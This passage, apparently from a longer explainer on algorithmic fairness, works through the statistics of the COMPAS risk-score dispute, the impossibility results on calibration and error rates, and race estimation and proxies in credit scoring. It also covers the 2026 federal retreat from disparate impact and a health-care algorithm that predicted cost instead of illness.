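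Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe designed the general score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. They said ProPublica merged three risk categories into two, took higher average scores for Black defendants as a sign of bias, and read meaning into a result that narrowly missed significance in a sample of more than 10,000. The objection about the score's purpose is fair, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the score before trial. Merging the categories makes little difference, because when Flores and colleagues redid the error tables with both possible cut-offs, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate each time. The rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with the lower cut-off, and 14% and 5% with the higher.

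Neither reply mentioned an error in ProPublica's two-year file. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the file includes 998 too many reoffenders, nearly a third of its two-year total. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to the others'. The correction makes COMPAS look like a worse predictor, with about half of all flags now wrong, but it does not change the dispute over race.

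### Why no tool could have satisfied both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' numbers in a single equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN have the outcome, and the rule flags all of them except the share it misses:

TP = pN · (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value (PPV) determines how many false positives come with those true positives. If 60% of flagged people have the outcome, for example, there are two false positives for every three true ones. In general,

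FP = TP · (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Putting the pieces together gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

The two groups of loan applicants from earlier can serve as a check. Both had a positive predictive value of 60%, but their base rates were 50% and 30% and their false negative rates 10% and 50%:

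group *a*: (0.5 / 0.5) · (0.4 / 0.6) · 0.9 = 0.60

group *b*: (0.3 / 0.7) · (0.4 / 0.6) · 0.5 = 0.14

These match the false positive rates from counting people directly. If both groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are equal. The first factor still depends on the base rate, which differs between the groups, so the false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are rules that produce no false positives or no true positives.

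In ProPublica's table, the first factor, the ratio of defendants who reoffended to those who didn't, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS's predictive value had been 61% and its false negative rate 37% for both races, as they were for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still have been 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were further apart, at 45% and 23%, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones.

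Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no flag at one cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for the scores themselves, using these conditions:

- Calibration within each group, in the strict sense.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
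- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores, using average scores instead of the share of people flagged. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

A short proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. In a calibrated group, the average score of everyone is the base rate p, so

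p = p · y + (1 − p) · x,

which rearranges to

p · (1 − y) = (1 − p) · x.

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, this equation must hold for two different values of p. It can do so only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means everyone who will have the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Among the loan applicants, those who would have repaid had an average score of 44% in group *a* and 26% in group *b*.

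When the base rates are equal, a lender could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score. That score would be useless for choosing between applicants, and the theorem does not show that a better one exists. Relaxing the conditions does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The results apply to any way of assigning risks, including a judge's private estimates.

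Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that it is sometimes possible to keep calibration and equalise just one kind of error, but the method is unattractive. It makes predictions worse for the group with the smaller error by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the people chosen have the outcome at the base rate on average. If predictions for the other group can't be improved, no other method does better.

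The method works only if the group with the smaller error would have a larger error than the other group once all its individual information was removed. The loan applicants don't meet this condition for either kind of error. Good payers have an average score of 44% in group *a* and 26% in group *b*, and even giving everyone in group *b* a score of 30% would raise the second average only to 30%. The bank could instead equalise the sum of the two average errors by choosing 16 of the 100 people in group *b* at random and giving each of them a score of 30%. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to such random selection in courts and hospitals, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to partly satisfy both.

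### What a gap in error rates can mean

These theorems show that some gap was unavoidable, but neither they nor the error rates show whether Black defendants in Broward faced a harsher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a higher false positive rate can arise in two ways. A judge may be detaining members of one group at a lower level of risk, which is discrimination. Or the judge may be using one threshold for everybody, and the group with more high-risk members will usually also have more people above it who would not have reoffended.

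This problem, called infra-marginality, also appeared in the loan example. It arises because error rates depend on each group's whole distribution of risk. The average of that distribution is the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different distributions, whatever information the model uses. The distribution's spread depends on the features, since informative ones move risk estimates towards 0 or 1 and uninformative ones leave them near the average.

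Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value, has the same defect because it averages over everyone above the cut-off. If one group's flagged members mostly have risks just over 50% and another's mostly have risks near 90%, their predictive values will differ even if the score is perfectly calibrated and the cut-off is the same for both. The calibration test that Flores and colleagues ran is a better defence of COMPAS because it compares people score by score.

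A group's false positive rate can also fall without the group being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors cracking down on minor drug offences in a way that mostly affects Black people. If this added 500 people to the Black column of ProPublica's table, all with low scores and none of whom reoffended, the 805 false positives would be a share of 2,295 people instead of 1,795. The rate would drop from 45% to 35%, making the tool fairer by this measure even though 500 more people had been through jail.

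### One threshold or two in Broward

To see what equal error rates would require, Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward data, using every available feature, including the COMPAS violence score. In their data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. They supposed that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which means detaining defendants whose estimated risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. Applying that threshold to everyone would jail more Black than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

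Equalising the false positive rates with the least overall loss requires a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these two figures against the opposite groups. That must be a slip, since it would widen the gap, and they later describe the threshold for white defendants as too strict.) Demographic parity requires almost the same thresholds, 31% and 16%.

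Under these thresholds, a court would detain white defendants with a 17% risk, which means detaining about six people for each violent crime prevented, though society is willing to detain only four. It would also release Black defendants with a 30% risk, even though detaining between three and four of them would prevent a violent crime. People mostly commit violence against those they know, so many victims of the extra crime would be Black. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that both communities could be better off with a single threshold. The two-threshold rule also fails the simplest test of disparate treatment, because the court must know a defendant's race to choose the threshold. In this case, equalizing error rates requires using race more heavily rather than removing it from the data.

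A court could also equalise the false positive rates by making its risk scores less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel pooled increasing numbers of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave everyone in the pool its average risk. Because the average for Black defendants was 21%, below the detention threshold, pooling moved people out of detention, including some of the most dangerous. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 76% to 57%, hardly better than chance. The people still in detention were there because of bad luck, not because they were the riskiest. Before the pooling, the model had ranked Black defendants' risk slightly more accurately than that of white defendants, whose AUC was 75%, so worse information about Black defendants could not explain their higher false positive rate.

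The exact thresholds are less reliable than the reasoning. Flores and colleagues report the same violent rearrest rates, 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants, from ProPublica's public file. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, that file omits everyone whose only new arrest was for a non-violent offence, though they should count as non-reoffenders when measuring violent reoffending. The file also repeats the mistake with the two-year cut-off. In ProPublica's fuller tables, the violent rearrest rates are 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants. With these lower rates, the thresholds needed for equal errors would change, but the court would still need a separate one for each group.

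### Arrests as a record of crime

All these figures use rearrest as the measure of reoffending. Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. This label bias could invalidate Northpointe's defence. To see how, suppose that police catch 90% of Black reoffenders and 75% of white ones, and that a reoffender's score doesn't affect the chance of being caught. Applying these invented percentages to ProPublica's counts gives an estimate of how many people in the "not rearrested" rows had reoffended.

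| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | Black, adjusted | White, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 57% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 70% | 79% |

The gap in base rates shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5. A flag no longer means the same for both races, since 79% of flagged white defendants had reoffended, compared with 70% of flagged Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates widens, because many of the white defendants whom ProPublica had counted as wrongly flagged had reoffended without being caught. So if Broward's police did arrest Black people more readily, ProPublica's case was stronger than its data showed, and no calibration test based on arrests could have revealed this.

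How much of this happened in Broward is unknown. In ProPublica's tables, the base rates for violent offences also differ, at 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants. Violent offences are probably better recorded, which suggests that policing is not the whole explanation. But COMPAS's general score predicts any new arrest, including for misdemeanours, where the records are most open to doubt. Health care has a similar problem when a model predicts patients' costs instead of their illness.

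*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) also reviews evidence that software for directing police patrols creates a feedback loop, even when researchers start with random data. Police patrol where the records show crime, see more crime there and add it to the records. Risk scores may create a similar loop. Judges detain people partly because of their scores, and the economist Bo Cowgill found that longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. If longer detention makes reoffending more likely, a high score helps cause the arrest that later counts as evidence of the score's accuracy.

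### The burden of unequal errors

Even with perfect records, a Black defendant who was never going to reoffend would have been about twice as likely to be flagged as a white defendant in the same position. It is little comfort to him that the statistics made this unavoidable. Chouldechova works out what the difference costs when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If unflagged people get the minimum penalty and flagged people the maximum, then, among those who would not reoffend, the average difference between the races is

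(maximum − minimum) · (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If a flag means 30 extra days in jail, for instance, ProPublica's rates imply that defendants who would not reoffend spend 13.5 extra days there on average if they are Black and 7 if they are white, a gap of about 6.5 days. The formula holds whether the gap comes from prejudice, base rates or the choice of cut-off. Chouldechova stresses that a tool can meet a statistical criterion of fairness and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how officials use it.

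The burden is too heavy to dismiss as a statistical artefact, but it does not follow that the rates should be equal.

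## Lending when race may not be used

ProPublica could look up each defendant's race in the sheriff's records, but most American lenders have no record of their customers' race. Federal law forbids them to use race in credit decisions and, outside mortgages and a few other cases, to ask about it. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats Black applicants therefore usually has to estimate who is Black.

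### What lenders may not use or ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) banned discrimination only by sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and protected people who exercise their rights under consumer credit law. The ban applies to every aspect of a credit transaction. A lender's scoring system may consider age if the system is statistically sound. Congress made no similar exception for race or sex, so it would be illegal for a lender to use separate versions of a model for men and women, as federal prisons do.

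The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's overview of those rules, lists both limits on collecting protected information and some collection required for monitoring. Mortgage lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers, which is why so much research on race and credit concerns mortgages. Some small-business lenders must report too, but in May 2026 the CFPB dropped loan prices, reasons for refusal and detailed racial categories from the data they supply. Credit card companies and car lenders generally don't know their customers' race.

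### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Auditors fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that came out of research on disparities in health care. It combines what a surname and a place each reveal:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) · Pr(place | race).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor works out the right-hand side for every race and scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the applicant's chance of being Black is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

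Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how the networking site LinkedIn uses BISG to test its ranking systems. Only about 6% of its American members have told the company their race. For the tests, LinkedIn combines those answers with BISG probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories, and it never assigns anyone to a single one. A member with a 73% chance of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black member. An auditor can treat loan applicants the same way:

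estimated refusal rate for Black applicants = Σ pᵢ · Dᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that applicant i is Black, and Dᵢ is 1 if the lender refused them and 0 if not.

This estimate can miss the discrimination it is meant to find. For example, if 50 Black and 50 white applicants live in the same mixed neighbourhood and their surnames reveal nothing about race, each has an estimated 50% chance of being Black. If the lender refuses 20 of the Black applicants and 10 of the white ones, the true refusal rates are 40% and 20%, but the formula gives 30% for both.

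*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) used mortgage applications, which record the applicant's true race, to examine how estimating race affects the measured gap between groups. Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race tended to understate the gap. Assigning people to a race when that probability exceeded a cut-off generally overstated it, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. An audit based on estimated race can therefore reveal a large gap, but is unreliable for a small one.

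### How an address takes over from race

Suppose a town has a north side and a south side, and two groups of equal size. In group *a*, 80% live in the south, and in group *b*, 80% live in the north. Living in the south adds 2 percentage points to the risk of default. Belonging to group *a* adds 10, perhaps because its families have smaller savings, which the loan application does not record.

A model that sees only addresses gives each side of town its average risk, in the same way that COMPAS averaged men and women. That comes to 14% in the south and 6% in the north, a difference of 8 points, although living in the south adds only 2. The other 6 points are the effect of group membership, which the model now attributes to the address. For a least-squares model the shift follows a simple formula:

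blind weight on x = β + γ · δ.

Here β is the weight on x in the aware model, γ is the weight on group membership, and δ is how much the share of people from group *a* rises when x rises by one unit. In the town, β + γδ = 2 + 10 · 0.6 = 8.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy. The modeller trains the model with the sensitive attribute, so that the address gets only its own weight. To score an applicant, the modeller then ignores that person's group and averages the predictions for all groups, using each group's share of the whole population. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) developed the same idea for insurers in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*. The result differs from a blind score only in its weights:

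blind score = Σₐ Pr(A = a | X = x) · r(x, a)

averaged score = Σₐ Pr(A = a) · r(x, a).

An applicant's blind score therefore changes when the neighbours change, while the averaged score uses the same shares for everybody.

| | Aware score (true risk) | Blind score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group *a*, south | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Group *b*, south | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| Group *a*, north | 14% | 6% | 9% |
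| Group *b*, north | 4% | 6% | 9% |

Averaging brings the difference between south and north back to 2 points. It also passes the simple test of disparate treatment, because two people with the same address get the same score whatever their group. Southerners from group *b* benefit most clearly. Their true risk is 6%, but the blind model scores them at 14% because they live among members of group *a*.

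Averaging makes the scores less accurate. In the south, 14% of borrowers default but the averaged score is 11%, while in the north 6% default and the score is 9%. A lender that breaks even at a 12% risk would refuse the whole south under the blind score. Under the averaged score it would accept everyone and lose money on the southern loans. Calibration within groups is worse, because group *a* defaults at an average of 15.6% and scores 10.6%, while group *b* defaults at 4.4% and scores 9.4%. If the lender charges by estimated risk, group *b* pays part of group *a*'s costs. A society may well want a ban on using race to have this effect, but it is a transfer between groups, not a correction of faulty estimates.

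The average score can also differ from the overall default rate. In the town, the errors cancel out because the effects of address and group are added together, but they might not if living in the south mattered more for one group than for the other. Lindholm and colleagues therefore rescale their prices so that an insurer's premiums still cover its expected claims.

Averaging also does not make the groups' outcomes equal. The south's 2 points remain and fall mainly on group *a*. They may not be an effect of living in the south, since an address can stand in for anything the lender has not recorded, such as insecure work. If almost nobody from group *b* lived in the south, the model's prediction for southerners in group *b* would be close to a guess, yet every southern applicant's score would depend on it.

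The method also requires data that most lenders are not allowed to collect. Lindholm and colleagues later designed a neural network that can be trained when only some customers have disclosed the attribute. It is unclear whether ECOA would allow a lender to train on race at all, even if no applicant's own race affected their score.

### A calibrated score that redlines

The town's blind score was miscalibrated within each group, so a calibration test would have exposed it, but redlining can pass that test. In the following example, a lender uses the ZIP-code score described earlier and breaks even on loans with a 10% risk. Every applicant has a true risk of either 5% or 35%, which the lender could determine from their income and credit history. Half of the applicants in the eastern district and nine in ten in the western district have a 5% risk. Within each district, Black and white applicants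 have the same mix of risks.

| | East, Black | East, white | West, Black | West, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| At 5% risk | 40 | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| At 35% risk | 40 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Score based on district alone | 20% | 20% | 8% | 8% |

The score never uses race, and it is perfectly calibrated by race: among applicants with a score of 20%, 20% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants would default, and among those with a score of 8%, 8% of each group would. Yet the lender refuses everyone in the east, including all 50 sound borrowers there, 40 of whom are Black. Across both areas, it refuses 40 of the 58 sound Black borrowers and 10 of the 82 sound white ones. It also lends to 10 people in the west whose risk is 35%.

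The lender would help nearly everyone by looking at income and credit history. It would accept the 140 applicants at 5% risk and expect 7 defaults, whereas now it accepts 100 people and expects 8. Error rates have faults as a measure, but comparing them here reveals a problem that checking calibration does not. Using the district score, the lender refuses 78% of the Black applicants who would have repaid, compared with 18% of the white ones. With individual scores, those figures fall to 33% and 13%. Ignoring income and credit history therefore caused two thirds of the original gap, and the rest remains because more of the Black applicants are at 35% risk.

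Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lender can produce such a coarse score without malice, since an inexperienced designer may leave out important predictors. In a Massachusetts case involving a similarly coarse score, the state's attorney general alleged that Earnest, a student loan company, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college in its underwriting model. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025.

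### Who gains when mortgage models improve

If coarse scores hurt sound borrowers in poor districts, more powerful models ought to help them, but those models may also be better at inferring an applicant's race from the other data. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these effects in *Predictably Unequal?*, using nearly ten million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They matched each loan's later payments with the borrower's race and income, as reported by the lender, and predicted which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years.

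The traditional model was logistic regression, in which each input raises or lowers the estimated risk in a fixed way. The newer model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can find inputs that matter only in combination. Neither model used race. The random forest predicted default better, but while about 65% of white and Asian borrowers got a lower risk estimate than under logistic regression, only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers did.

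They then simulated a market in which competing lenders set interest rates from these predictions. The random forest slightly increased the share of applicants who got a mortgage and slightly narrowed the racial gap in approvals. But it made interest rates more unequal, both between racial groups and within them. Whether the new technology is good for Black borrowers therefore depends on whether one looks at approvals or interest rates.

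Little of this came from inferring race. To check, Fuster and colleagues added the borrowers' race to the traditional model. If the random forest did better mainly by inferring who was Black, adding race should have closed most of the gap between the two models, but the traditional model improved only a little. Most of the random forest's advantage, and most of the change in interest rates, came from its greater flexibility in using the permitted inputs.

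A model's flexibility alone can divide borrowers. Suppose the old model gives three people a risk of 10% each, and the new, more flexible one gives two of them 6% and the third 18%. The average hasn't changed and most people gain, but the third person's loan becomes much more expensive. If Black borrowers are more often in the third person's position, the gap in rates widens even though the model has no information about anyone's race, and stricter rules against proxies would do little to prevent this.

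Despite its size, the study has default data only for people who received mortgages, in years when lenders were cautious after the financial crisis. Any conclusion about how the models would treat applicants whom those lenders turned away is therefore an extrapolation.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disparate impact law is another way to deal with unequal results, and until 2026 Regulation B applied it to credit as the "effects test". For a credit model, looking for a less discriminatory practice means looking for another model that predicts about as well but refuses fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

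The two-district lender makes this easy. Its current score approves 20% of Black and 80% of white applicants. Individual scores would approve 58% and 82%, with more loans and fewer defaults. Real lenders already use individual data, so they search among many similar models. One method is to retrain the model with different inputs or settings and compare the results. Another is to change what the algorithm minimises, from prediction error alone to

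prediction error + λ · (gap between groups),

and to raise λ until accuracy begins to suffer. The search needs each past applicant's race, or a BISG estimate of it, but the finished model doesn't use race to score anyone.

Searching for a less discriminatory model works more often than one might expect, because many models can be about equally accurate but make mistakes on different people. Some therefore refuse more Black applicants than others for no commercial benefit. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should therefore have a duty to search. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used freely available software to look for alternatives to credit card companies' models, and that some of the alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well.

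Failing to find a less discriminatory model doesn't prove that none exists. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) present a method for simple linear models that either finds an alternative with a smaller gap that meets set performance limits or certifies that there isn't one. On several consumer finance datasets, they found models that discriminated needlessly.

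Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) are more cautious in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A model that looks fairer and equally accurate on past applicants may not remain so with new ones. They conclude that the legal definition of a less discriminatory alternative can't rest on numbers alone and must also depend on what search would be reasonable. They also prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally hard, though they consider this a weak excuse for not searching in practice.

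Lenders and critics disagree about what counts as "equally accurate", and no statistical definition determines how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. The online lender Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its model, and in 2024 the two reached an impasse. The firm had found an alternative model that reduced disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart would not accept the loss of accuracy, which the firm considered too small to matter.

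### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

The legal pressure to search has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026, effective 21 July. By then the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

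Regulation B now states that ECOA contains no "effects test". A neutral criterion breaks the rules only if it is a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that trait. The CFPB also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which ECOA allows for people with particular social needs.

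Other agencies followed within months. The Transportation Department announced its change in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department removed the standard from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It had most often applied the standard to school discipline. The change took effect immediately, without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

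The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The agency argued that these cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Department of Health and Human Services also ended its use of disparate impact under Title VI with a final rule in 2026 (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

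### The law that remains

The CFPB can rewrite its rules but not ECOA itself, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court vacated one of the first two rulings on other grounds. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns lenders that courts may not agree with the CFPB's new reading.

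Two lawsuits against the CFPB may bring an answer. Fair housing groups filed the first in May 2026. In October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Mortgage lenders face more legal risk than card companies because the Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate impact claims. State law may apply to other kinds of credit. Corbett-Davies and Goel name Illinois and California as states with broader disparate impact laws than the federal ones, and Massachusetts was enforcing its own in the Earnest case. The federal retreat probably matters more in schools and transport, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unintended effects. That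 left enforcement to the federal agencies, which have now withdrawn the rules.

Some lenders supported the CFPB's change but asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own lending, since they are still expected under other laws to avoid unjustified disparities. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws.

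### The case for and against the effects test

Part of the dispute is about what Congress wrote. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race. The CFPB contrasts this with employment law, which also forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of their race, and concludes that ECOA is about motives. Its opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA, and that a Senate committee told courts in a 1976 report to look at the effects of lenders' practices, citing *Griggs* as a guide. They also note that ECOA bases punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that a committee report is not law, and that the damages clause may refer to degrees of intent.

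The other part is about the test's effect on lenders. A bank that fears a lawsuit over unequal refusals has to study results by race and may adjust its standards to even them out. The CFPB believes this pushes lenders into the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids governments to practise. Industry groups add that lenders already have every reason to lend to anyone who will repay, and that legal uncertainty discourages them from trying new methods. According to Claims Journal, critics also say the theory wrongly presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

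Opponents of the change told the CFPB that the agency had not produced a single example of a lender balancing by race. They also argued that the number of loans is not fixed, so helping one applicant need not hurt another. That is true of the two-district lender, which can approve sound borrowers in the east without refusing any in the west, but less true of the averaged score, under which low-risk borrowers can end up paying for others. The objection to racial balancing is strong when a lender must give up accuracy to close a gap, but it hardly applies when a fairer model predicts just as well.

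Critics of disparate impact are also right that unequal refusal rates don't prove discrimination by themselves, since groups can differ in risk. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites evidence that lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants even when credit score, income and loan size are the same. This is stronger evidence than a raw comparison of refusal rates, though other differences between applicants may explain some of the gap. But disparate impact doctrine never made a gap illegal by itself, since a lender could still offer a business justification.

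The test of intent is weakest for models. Consumer groups told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. The CFPB replied that neutral criteria adopted as deliberate proxies remain illegal, and that disparate impact claims burden developers whose models might widen access to credit. But nobody at the lender in the divided town chose to give address four times the weight it should have. The algorithm set that weight once race was removed, so an investigation would find no intent.

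## A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

A missed loan payment is close to what a lender wants to predict. Hospitals have no equally direct record of how much care a patient will need, so many predict next year's medical bills instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that this substitution caused one widely used algorithm to rank Black patients below white patients who were less ill, even though race was not among its inputs.

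### Who got extra help

The algorithm picked candidates for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

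The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were white. The software used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

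At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how this gap affected places on the programme. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the gap but does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illness in the year being predicted, which no algorithm has in advance. It also never brought in a white patient from below the threshold,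 however ill.

### What each family of measures finds

The algorithm passes the simple test of disparate treatment because it does not use race. Whether it passes a calibration test depends on the outcome. Let C be a patient's cost and H the number of active chronic conditions. Both are quantities, so the test compares averages:

E[C | S = s, Black] ≈ E[C | S = s, white]

E[H | S = s, Black] > E[H | S = s, white].

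The score is close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score is not calibrated for health, because Black and white patients with the same score differed in how ill they were.

Both findings can be true because caring for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than caring for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, jobs and child care, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system.

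Classification parity can mislead here about which group the model disadvantages. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released, to build a race-blind model that predicted which patients would be among the most expensive tenth. If the programme had room for 2% of patients and took those with the highest predicted risk, it would enrol 205 Black patients, or nearly 4% of all Black patients, compared with under 2% of white patients. The false negative rate was also lower for Black patients, so an auditor might well conclude that the model favoured them.

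Equalising the false negative rates would cut the number of Black patients enrolled from 205 to 113, and demographic parity would do the same. The programme would also reach slightly fewer high-cost patients, 747 instead of 758. Black enrolment would fall because Black patients at the hospital were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2, and so cost more overall, despite costing less at any given level of illness. Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs, so the same constraints would raise Black enrolment.

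### Why the cost records could not reveal the problem

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending for a white patient but only $2,000 for a Black patient, and a model predicts every bill perfectly. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both score $10,000. Both error rates are zero in both groups, and the scores are perfectly calibrated for cost.

A second hospital could have the same scores, decisions and bills even if it treated patients of both races equally and everyone with a $10,000 bill had four conditions. Any measure calculated from scores, decisions, bills and race would give the same result at both hospitals, although only the first passes over sicker people. An auditor needs some record of illness to tell them apart.

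In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this "label choice bias", and contrast it with the bias of an algorithm that has the right target but predicts it badly for one group. Their example of the second kind is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs and is less accurate for Black patients. Comparing its readings with true blood oxygen reveals the error. There is no such automatic check for a badly chosen target, because someone first has to state what the algorithm should predict. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) also concludes that label choice bias is harder to detect than other kinds. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found that it was also far more common than bias in predicting the right target.

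### What adding race would do

Suppose the first hospital uses a model that has only the number of conditions to go on, and that one in ten of the patients with four conditions is Black. The blind score for four conditions is

0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $8,000 = $9,800.

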